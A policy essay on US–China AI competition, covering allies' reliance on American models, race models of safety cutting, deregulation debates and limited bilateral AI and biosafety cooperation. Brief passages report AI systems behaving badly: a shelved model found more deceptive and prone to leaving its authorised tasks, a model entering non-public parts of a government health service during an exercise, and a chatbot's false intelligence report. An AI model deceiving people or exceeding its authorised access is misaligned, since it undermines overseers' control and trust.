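Access doesn't have to be perfect to be worth relying on. Suppose that a German hospital group gains €100 million a year from an American model and would gain €80 million from an open-weight model on its own computers. If it relied on the American model and suddenly lost it, the disruption would cost €150 million. With p as the chance of this happening in a given year, the American model is the better choice if

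100 − 150p > 80, or p < 0.13.

The group should accept a risk of up to about one in eight. If the open-weight model improved enough to be worth €95 million, the acceptable risk would fall to about one in 30. The United States therefore has to become more dependable as open-weight models catch up, or it will lose customers even if it never repeats the June order.

The hospital group could also use the American model and keep the other one ready. If that costs €5 million a year and reduces the damage from an interruption to €20 million, it is worthwhile when

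150p > 5 + 20p, or p > 0.04.

These figures are invented, but they suggest that most organisations should respond to the events of June 2026 by arranging a backup, and that few need to give up American models.

### Tariffs and unequal rules

American trade policy has also made the coalition less attractive. Washington said in January 2026 that it would invite India to join Pax Silica, while it was charging tariffs of 50 percent on many Indian goods. The EU accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports in 2025. A tariff on German machine tools makes American chip factories more expensive to build, which undermines the idea of a pooled market.

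The Trump administration can reply that tariffs have raised far more money than Pax Silica has. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States and South Korea promised $350 billion, in exchange for lower tariffs. If the money arrives, it could pay for many factories. But a government that invests under threat will want to reduce its exposure to the next threat, which is the opposite of what a coalition that shares technology needs.

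Singapore has a more specific complaint about the November 2026 chip rule. Although Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, the rule's exemption for American-headquartered companies lets an American cloud company expand there more easily than a local competitor can.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since American companies answer to American courts and officials already had doubts about Singapore's Megaspeed. But a company's nationality is a crude guide to whether it will obey the rules. The government could offer the same exemption to any company that accepted the kind of tracking G42 has proposed, which would reward good behaviour and give allied companies a fair chance.

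Some defend American leadership more broadly, arguing that it benefits allies. If American companies lost their lead, the best available models might come from China, and allies would be no more independent than before. Helberg points to Israel and the UAE as small countries that have built strong technology industries with American products. Bean adds that separate agreements with each country let Washington draw on that country's strengths.

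This is a persuasive argument for working with the United States, but it doesn't require the United States to leave its partners uncertain about what it will do. ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps* objects that the administration allowed H200 sales to China the same week it launched the coalition. The Elcano Royal Institute thinks the plan is to sell older chips widely and keep the newest technology for allies. If that is right, the main benefit of membership is access to the newest technology, which members lost in June.

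### What middle powers can do instead

Governments without a leading AI developer often say they want technological sovereignty. The more useful definition of this is being able to choose which technology to use, run it under their own laws and keep using it if a foreign supplier leaves, though the phrase can also mean making everything at home. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates the cost of several versions of sovereignty.

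| Option | Who could do it | Approximate cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training frontier models | Only the United States and China for now | Over $1 billion per training run by 2027, plus $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Foreign chip factories and lithography |
| Running models at home | Most rich countries and many middle-income ones | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Imported chips |
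| Regional pooling | The EU, or a group with a rich sponsor | €200 billion, the EU's target | Imported chips |
| Chinese open-weight models | Almost any country with a data centre | A few million dollars per installation | Chips, and new models from China |
| China's organisations and training | Mainly developing countries | Little money, some American suspicion | Chinese suppliers |
| Non-alignment | Countries that both powers want, such as India | Duplicate systems and slower licences | The patience of both powers |

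A country can spend heavily on AI and still depend on foreign technology. The UAE has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024 and developed its own Falcon models, but it relies on American chips. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

Britain has committed £2 billion to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030, and a group of British companies is building an open-weight model. Britain's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, uses about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster uses about 25 to 35 times as much. Computing on Isambard-AI's scale is enough to run and test models and adapt them for British hospitals and courts, but not enough to keep up with OpenAI.

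Smaller budgets can still pay for useful AI projects. Adapting an existing model to a national language costs single-digit millions of dollars, and India's Sarvam models already support health and education services in Indian languages. Kenya is using its geothermal power to attract a data centre with foreign partners. For a poor country, though, ordinary security measures such as updating old software would probably prevent more harm per dollar than any AI project.

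Through regional pooling, the EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI projects, including four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Colossus 2, the American data centre built by Elon Musk's company, has about 550,000. European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry, which makes training AI models more expensive.

European countries pooled money to build the Galileo satellite navigation system because the United States controlled GPS and could deny the service in a crisis, even though most EU countries were American allies. A navigation satellite works for more than a decade and its signal doesn't have to improve much each year, but a European frontier model would fall behind within months unless the EU kept paying for new ones. Pooling therefore makes more sense for computing capacity, which members can use for any model, than for a single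 European model.

**Chinese open-weight models.** A country can keep a downloaded model whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and its developer recommends at least 64 chips. At the earlier estimate of $40,000 a chip, that comes to

64 × $40,000 ≈ $2.6 million,

before electricity and staff. A ministry could afford this as a backup, while a national health service would need many copies.

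The choice still has risks. Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, China could keep its next generation of models closed, and most of the best chips for running these models are American. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models led Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies to publicly defend open models. *Sovereign by necessity?* sensibly advises governments to store their own copies of the parameters, because Washington or Beijing could close the website that hosts them.

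On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards and that most members are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Beijing presents the organisation as an open, inclusive alternative to American export controls.

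China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). The offer is attractive to governments that Pax Silica hasn't invited, and accepting it costs almost nothing. The organisation is still settling its leadership and rules, so it is too early to say what members will get or how much influence China will have over them.

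China is less able to offer hardware. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that a shortage of chips has forced Chinese companies to serve their own market first and give up sales in countries such as India. A country that wanted a large data centre in 2026 would probably still need American chips, even if it signed an agreement in Shanghai.

A country can also remain non-aligned and deal with both sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation three weeks later. It has minerals that the United States wants and a long border with China, so each side has a reason to tolerate its ties with the other.

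India has a different kind of bargaining power, which comes from its huge market and many engineers. Bhandari expects it to keep hedging against dependence on the United States even after joining Pax Silica. Three months before the June order, he also advised American officials to assure India that they won't arbitrarily withdraw technology it adopts. The drawback for India is that it has to maintain relations with suppliers who distrust each other, and American officials may scrutinize its chip orders more closely.

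Small countries have less room to stay equally close to both powers. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that a country can do so only while Washington sees no threat to critical US supply chains. A country with no scarce minerals or large market would have little to bargain with if Washington changed its mind. It would do better to negotiate through a regional group and to have a downloaded AI model ready before it needs one.

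## Whether racing makes states and companies cut safety

Many American officials call the contest with China a race and conclude that the country shouldn't risk slowing down for safety. A race differs from ordinary rivalry because it has a finish line and a prize for getting there first. Roald Amundsen and Robert Scott raced to the South Pole in 1911, and Scott gained almost nothing by coming second. Toyota and Volkswagen, by contrast, have competed for decades, and whichever sells fewer cars this year can try again next year.

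In a security dilemma, one country takes a step to defend itself, another sees that step as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. This can happen even if neither expects to gain from winning a race. Washington describes its chip controls as defensive, but Beijing sees them as containment and spends more on its own chips. Some in Washington then treat that spending as proof that the controls were needed. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that talk of a race can start a security dilemma between countries that were not racing.

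The AI race has a finish line only if some capability gives whoever gets it first a lasting advantage. The usual candidate is AI that improves its own successors. Arbel and Tokson doubt this would be enough, because a follower would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. A leader can also help its followers without meaning to. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compares superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to the atomic bomb, which only the United States had for its first four years.

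Biotechnology is even less like a race. Two companies can race to patent the same molecule, but Akeso's ivonescimab reached patients ten years after Merck's Keytruda and may still beat it. Regulators also require every company to run trials, even if it is in a hurry.

Biological weapons are closer to a security dilemma. The Soviet Union kept a huge secret weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. Ken Alibek, who helped run it, said he and his colleagues wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Alibek said workers there had left off an exhaust filter.

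### A model of two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety competing teams would give up. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest score,

c − s,

builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

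Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and let μ be 1. They are in the same position, so they choose the same level of safety and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the extra chance of winning is worth ε × s × e. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, which costs ε/2. Both teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the cost:

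s × e = 1/2, or s = 1/(2e).

With an enmity of 1, they choose a safety of 0.5 and have a 50 percent chance of disaster, but with an enmity of 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk disappears.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for other cases, still with μ at 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
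|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More enmity and more teams both make disaster more likely here. Disaster is less likely when teams don't know their own strength, because a team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. Once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals' strength can reduce the risk. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams that know both their own and each other's strength have a 42 percent chance of disaster, compared with 56 percent if each knows only its own. AI developers already know their own strength and can see each other's models on public leaderboards, so secrecy is unlikely to restore the lower risk in the first column.

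Adding teams can lower the risk. In one case, it falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. In that case μ is 4, which means capability matters far more to winning than cutting safety does, enmity is 0.5, and each team knows only its own capability. The risk falls because weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

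The model assumes that safety work always slows development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that developers can build powerful AI faster if they ignore safety. But some safety work also improves the product. A company that gives an AI agent access to its accounts wants the agent to stay within its instructions. If safety work slowed development half as much, it would have the same effect as doubling μ. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the three risks in the table would fall from 50, 67 and 67 percent to 0, 33 and 42 percent.

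The model also assumes that a disaster harms every team equally. That fits a superintelligence that escapes human control, but when a chatbot gives bad medical advice, the harm falls on its users and the company they sue. Suppose that a failed project harmed only the team behind it, and the other team could still finish its own AI later and gain the full value of 1. The two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 would then choose a safety of 0.75, which halves the risk to 25 percent, because each team would have less reason to cut corners if it could still succeed after a reckless rival failed.

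The race model's weakest assumption appears to be that the winner takes everything. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data from the programming tool Cursor showing that its most-used AI model changed nearly every month in 2025. A developer that comes second can still sell its AI, so it has less to lose than the race model assumes, which has the same effect as lower enmity.

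The model therefore describes a contest for superintelligence much better than the market for chatbots. It also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who can punish a careless developer before any disaster. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, writes in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that companies can be racing even though going fast isn't clearly good for them. A government that believes in the prize may cut safety even if the prize doesn't exist.

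### Whether a lead buys time for caution

Some people who worry about AI disasters want the United States to develop AI faster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, the country could use part of it to spend extra months on safety. Trump has made a simpler argument, that winning would itself help address the risks, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

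The model supports Aschenbrenner up to a point. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It gains by doing so only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e) without provoking the follower. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 75 percent if the lead is 0.25 and 25 percent if the lead is 0.75.

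In practice, the United States doesn't have much of a lead to use for safety work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That is long enough to test a model thoroughly, but probably not to solve a research problem that has been open for years.

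In the model, a leader can use its lead only to improve safety, but a real company can instead use the time to win customers or get further ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would choose safety, since it has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people want. They also warn that an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator in the United States.

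Several American companies share the lead over China, and they often overtake one another within weeks. If Anthropic paused for six months, OpenAI would pass it long before DeepSeek did. American developers can use the lead to work on safety only if the government makes them all slow down together, and many people who talk about the race oppose rules that would let it do so.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, object that the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect a war. If superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage, China has a strong motive to attack before the Americans finish building it. They call this a trust dilemma, which is much like the assurance game between suppliers of chipmaking tools. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that winning the race would let a country dominate the loser.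 If they are right, an attack is less likely, but there is also less reason to race.

Aschenbrenner's argument would be much more convincing if the government said in advance which test results would make it pause, and for how long. Without such a commitment, officials can always decide that the lead is too small to allow a pause.

### The argument against deregulation

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He identifies three assumptions behind it: that a lead gained by deregulating will last, that rules slow developers down a lot, and that winning adds more to national security than careless development takes away.

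As evidence against a lasting lead, Abiri cites the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Arena, which fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Percentages on Arena mean very little, but Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models lag American ones by an average of seven months also suggests that leads are short. However, even a short lead can matter in hacking.

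Abiri is less convincing on whether rules slow developers down. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, whose median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the system from 1992 onwards. The reforms let the agency charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, so the example shows that better funding makes a regulator faster, but it is little evidence of how much regulation itself slows developers. Abiri also reports that Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE Bot for about six months while Chinese officials assessed it. He uses this to show that China regulates AI too, but a six-month wait would use up most of a seven-month American lead.

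A shorter review would reduce the public lead by much less. If the US government held each new model for a month, the lead would shrink by about a seventh. It wouldn't keep shrinking with every release, because engineers can work on the next model while officials test the last one.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on which rule officials remove. Rules that make developers guard against theft protect both safety and the American lead. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The companies could use those exchanges to train their own models. A government that dropped security rules to win the race would make such collection easier.

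Abiri calls the deregulation mutual because he sees China loosening its rules too. In July 2023 the Chinese government dropped a licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, apparently to help its developers. But it kept the security assessments and strict controls on content, and Abiri acknowledges that China has deregulated more narrowly than the United States.

### Who is talking about a race

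Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race between the US and China began as a fiction. In his 2025 essay *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025), he points out that people in the West do nearly all the talking about a race for global dominance, and that many of them gain from it through investment or looser rules. In *The Wire China*, he and Kristy Loke write that most of Beijing's influential advisers don't think artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent. There has been no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and they see the race to AGI as one between American companies.

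Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, gives examples of who gains from talk of a race. In its 2025 submission on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules. In 2017 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay that now manages more than $1.5 billion. Transformer also has an interest in the debate, as it discloses, because its main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks.

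The claim that China is racing to build AGI could be true even if some people profit from making it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and since Ó hÉigeartaigh's essay the Chinese government has promised to explore paths towards it. Beijing would also have good reasons to hide a serious attempt. But a serious state project would have to take scarce chips from companies like Alibaba, which would be hard to conceal, and Transformer reports no move to centralise computing power.

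Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right that Beijing was not racing to AGI when he wrote. China could still build models that break into American networks without aiming for AGI, but a rival that isn't racing leaves more time to test, which weakens the case for dropping safety rules.

### What officials and companies have done

Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, has most openly put speed ahead of safety. When he ordered the armed forces to adopt AI, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Imperfectly aligned AI doesn't reliably do what people intend.

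In other cases China looks more like a justification than a cause. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order on AI safety, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. A week later David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that R1 proved Trump right, but R1 can't have been the reason for a repeal promised the year before.

Opponents of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, ran a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it judged models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. In 2025 lobbyists used the China argument to support a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The House passed the ban, but the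 Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California adopted a lighter safety law that September.

The clearest test came in May 2026, when Trump was due to sign an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new models. He called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. Lawfare reports that he told reporters the order could get in the way of America's lead over China. But Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) quotes people who said that several chief executives couldn't attend, and Fortune (2026) attributed the decision to lobbying by technology billionaires. On 2 June Trump signed a version that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Fortune (2026) couldn't tell how far it differed from the May text, so the only certain effect was a 12-day delay.

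*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for safety. This fits the model, in which each team is willing to be more careful if the others are too. Trump refused, citing competition with China. If that was his real reason, rivalry between states stopped a government from ending a dangerous race between companies. But his allies also called the companies' fears exaggerated or self-serving, so he might have refused anyway.

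The evidence that companies have cut safety points mostly to commercial competition as the cause. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to check new models, after allowing months for GPT-4. People familiar with the tests blamed pressure to keep up with rivals such as Google, Meta and xAI, while OpenAI said automation had made testing more efficient. That month OpenAI also announced that it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, a rule that covers Chinese and American competitors alike.

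Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. *Time* reported that the company had dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made little sense to make such commitments alone while competitors pushed ahead.

Google is the better example of a company citing rivalry between states. In February 2025 it dropped its 2018 pledge not to use AI for weapons, and its executives wrote that democracies should lead in a global competition for AI. Google also had a commercial motive, since it wanted more military contracts.

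Companies sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns despite competition. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cites a report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a successor in November, and few businesses would have wanted an agent with those faults. But OpenAI still gave up a release while American and Chinese competitors were close behind.

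The US government has also put caution ahead of competition with China. Its June 2026 order on Fable 5 kept one of the best American models off the market for nearly three weeks.

### Telling the two kinds of competition apart

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Both give developers reasons to hurry, so a shorter safety test does not by itself show which race caused it. Even a reaction to a Chinese model may be purely commercial. If OpenAI rushes out a cheap model because customers are leaving for DeepSeek, it would probably have done the same if they were leaving for a French company.

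Researchers could start by recording how many days each American developer spent testing each model. They could then check whether testing became shorter after major Chinese releases such as R1 and Kimi K3, and whether it shrank just as much after releases by American competitors. A drop only after Chinese releases would suggest that a competitor's nationality matters, especially if the Chinese models had taken few customers from American developers.

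Government decisions would be better evidence. Suppose an agency planned to test a model for a month, learned of a Chinese advance and approved the model after a week. If officials recorded China as the reason and no company had asked for the change, rivalry between states would be the most likely cause. Military programmes are useful to study because they don't compete for customers. Investigators could compare the tests required before and after Hegseth's order, and check whether the Pentagon shortened them more for systems meant to counter China than for payroll software.

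## What rivals can still do together on AI and biological safety

Competition can crowd out diplomacy as well as safety work. Rivals may pass up agreements that would make both safer because they don't trust each other, their laws forbid the necessary contact, or politicians at home would attack anyone who signs.

The lack of a US–China agreement on AI doesn't prove that rivalry prevents cooperation. If Trump opposes AI rules because he thinks they hurt American business, he would probably oppose an AI treaty with France too. Rivalry also creates a need for some kinds of cooperation, such as a hotline to avoid an accidental war, which the United States and Canada don't need.

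### AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution's *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Brookings has an interest in saying so, but Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* dates the start of the talks to October 2019, long before the governments took up the subject.

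The statement took more than a year to negotiate, even though the United States had made a similar promise on its own in 2022. It does not cover AI in early-warning systems, where a false alarm could lead a human to launch.

Talks picked up in 2026. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). The Chinese commerce ministry says officials held a first AI dialogue during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

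Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

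Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) suggests that a near miss prompted the channel. It cites a CNN report from 18 September, based on four sources, about American special operations analysts who used an AI chatbot that spring. The chatbot produced a false report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the chatbot's report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. Neither government has linked the episode to the channel, and the two were already discussing AI guardrails in May, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

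Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American rule on chips in overseas data centres. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent announced a further agreement on military AI.

AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent described the military agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Many warships have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first wording would ban this automatic fire, but the second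 would allow it.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that AI should always remain under human control and doesn't mention military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it, but Xinhua's account doesn't mention a session. Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or may have treated the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange.

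| Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Both governments agreed in November 2024 |
| AI dialogue | Both agreed, with a first session in September 2026 and a second unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to create it, without publishing any rules |
| Military crisis memorandum | Both agreed in September 2026 to sign one |
| Human involvement in major military operations | Bessent announced it, but China's account of the meeting leaves it out |

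This record contradicts the strongest version of the crowding-out claim. China took part in the September talks less than two weeks after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. Xi also met Trump despite the new chip rule.

So far, the US and Chinese governments have agreed only to measures that require very little of them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

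### Making an incident channel work

The two governments haven't said who will staff the incident channel, which incidents they will report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said he wants prompt warnings about serious incidents, as well as an exchange of methods for testing models before release.

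*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, an account tied to China's state broadcaster, proposes a more detailed agenda in which the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk, then set deadlines for reporting incidents and consequences for failing to report them. Huxiu adds that China wants equal terms and doesn't want the United States to decide alone what counts as serious.

Past experience gives reason for caution about hotlines, which help only if both sides answer. The United States and the Soviet Union set theirs up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow, as Lawfare recounts. But Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* reports that Chinese leaders didn't answer American calls after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter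 collided in 2001. The American and Chinese defence ministries have a phone link, but arranging a call takes 48 hours' notice.

Governments might have to respond to an AI incident within hours. EconoTimes reports that one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If it had entered a Chinese ministry's network instead, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether it was an accident or an American attack.

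Suppose they start by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the intrusion is deliberate. They expect Washington to send an alert after 90 percent of accidents, and to send a false one to disguise 30 percent of attacks. If an alert arrives, the chance of an attack falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8 percent.

If no alert arrives, it rises to

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64 percent.

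The alert is reassuring only because Chinese officials expect Washington to be fairly honest. If they thought it would claim an accident 90 percent of the time whether or not there had been one, an alert would leave their estimate at 20 percent.

A channel for the United States and China to tell each other about accidents carries a risk, because once it exists, silence looks suspicious. Washington might be silent because it doesn't know about an accident. American and Chinese developers would therefore have to report serious incidents to their own governments quickly. The two governments could build trust by using the channel for minor incidents first.

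### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply. Members are supposed to report each year on their high-security laboratories and related work. Many don't, and nobody verifies the reports of those that do. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China can each veto an investigation.

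The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories set up in the early 1970s that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

Soviet officials blamed the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk on contaminated meat. The American biologist Matthew Meselson initially found that explanation plausible, but in the early 1990s he and his colleagues went to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military plant. Good evidence had survived, but outsiders took more than a decade to reach it.

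In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to allow visits to one another's non-military biological sites. The visits stopped within a few years, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

Rivalry doesn't fully explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system until George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in 2001, when relations between the United States and Russia were fairly good. American officials argued that inspectors would miss cheaters while exposing the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. They were right that cheating would be hard to catch, since a factory can use the same steel tank to grow a vaccine or anthrax, and can clean it before an inspector arrives. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his government would develop an AI system to verify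 compliance with the convention, but AI can't replace access to the laboratories.

Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is a good reason not to give up anything important in return for an unverified promise. The United States risked little by joining the convention, because Richard Nixon had already ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The agreements on nuclear weapons and military AI are similarly low-risk for now, since they require neither country to give up anything it plans to use.

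### Smallpox and outbreak data

The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States contributed money and experts. The American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson led an intensified campaign at the World Health Organization from 1967, when smallpox was killing around two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

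The smallpox eradication campaign required little trust between the United States and the Soviet Union. The vaccine was an old technology, so sharing it revealed no secrets, and doctors could easily see whether cases were falling. The military rivalry continued, however. Alibek later wrote that Soviet scientists had turned a smallpox strain from India into a weapon. The campaign's success made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating people.

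Sharing data on new outbreaks can bring similar benefits today. On 11 January 2020 a Chinese team and an Australian colleague published the genome of the virus that causes Covid-19, and the American company Moderna finished designing its vaccine two days later. But Chinese authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the day after publication. In June 2025 a WHO expert group said that China still hadn't provided hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, or the information it had requested about laboratories in Wuhan.

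The United States has weakened outbreak cooperation too. Reuters reported in 2020 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 in the two years before the pandemic. The United States left the WHO in January 2026, so it has less influence over the organisation that asks China for missing data. It also stayed out of the pandemic agreement that WHO members, including China, adopted in May 2025.

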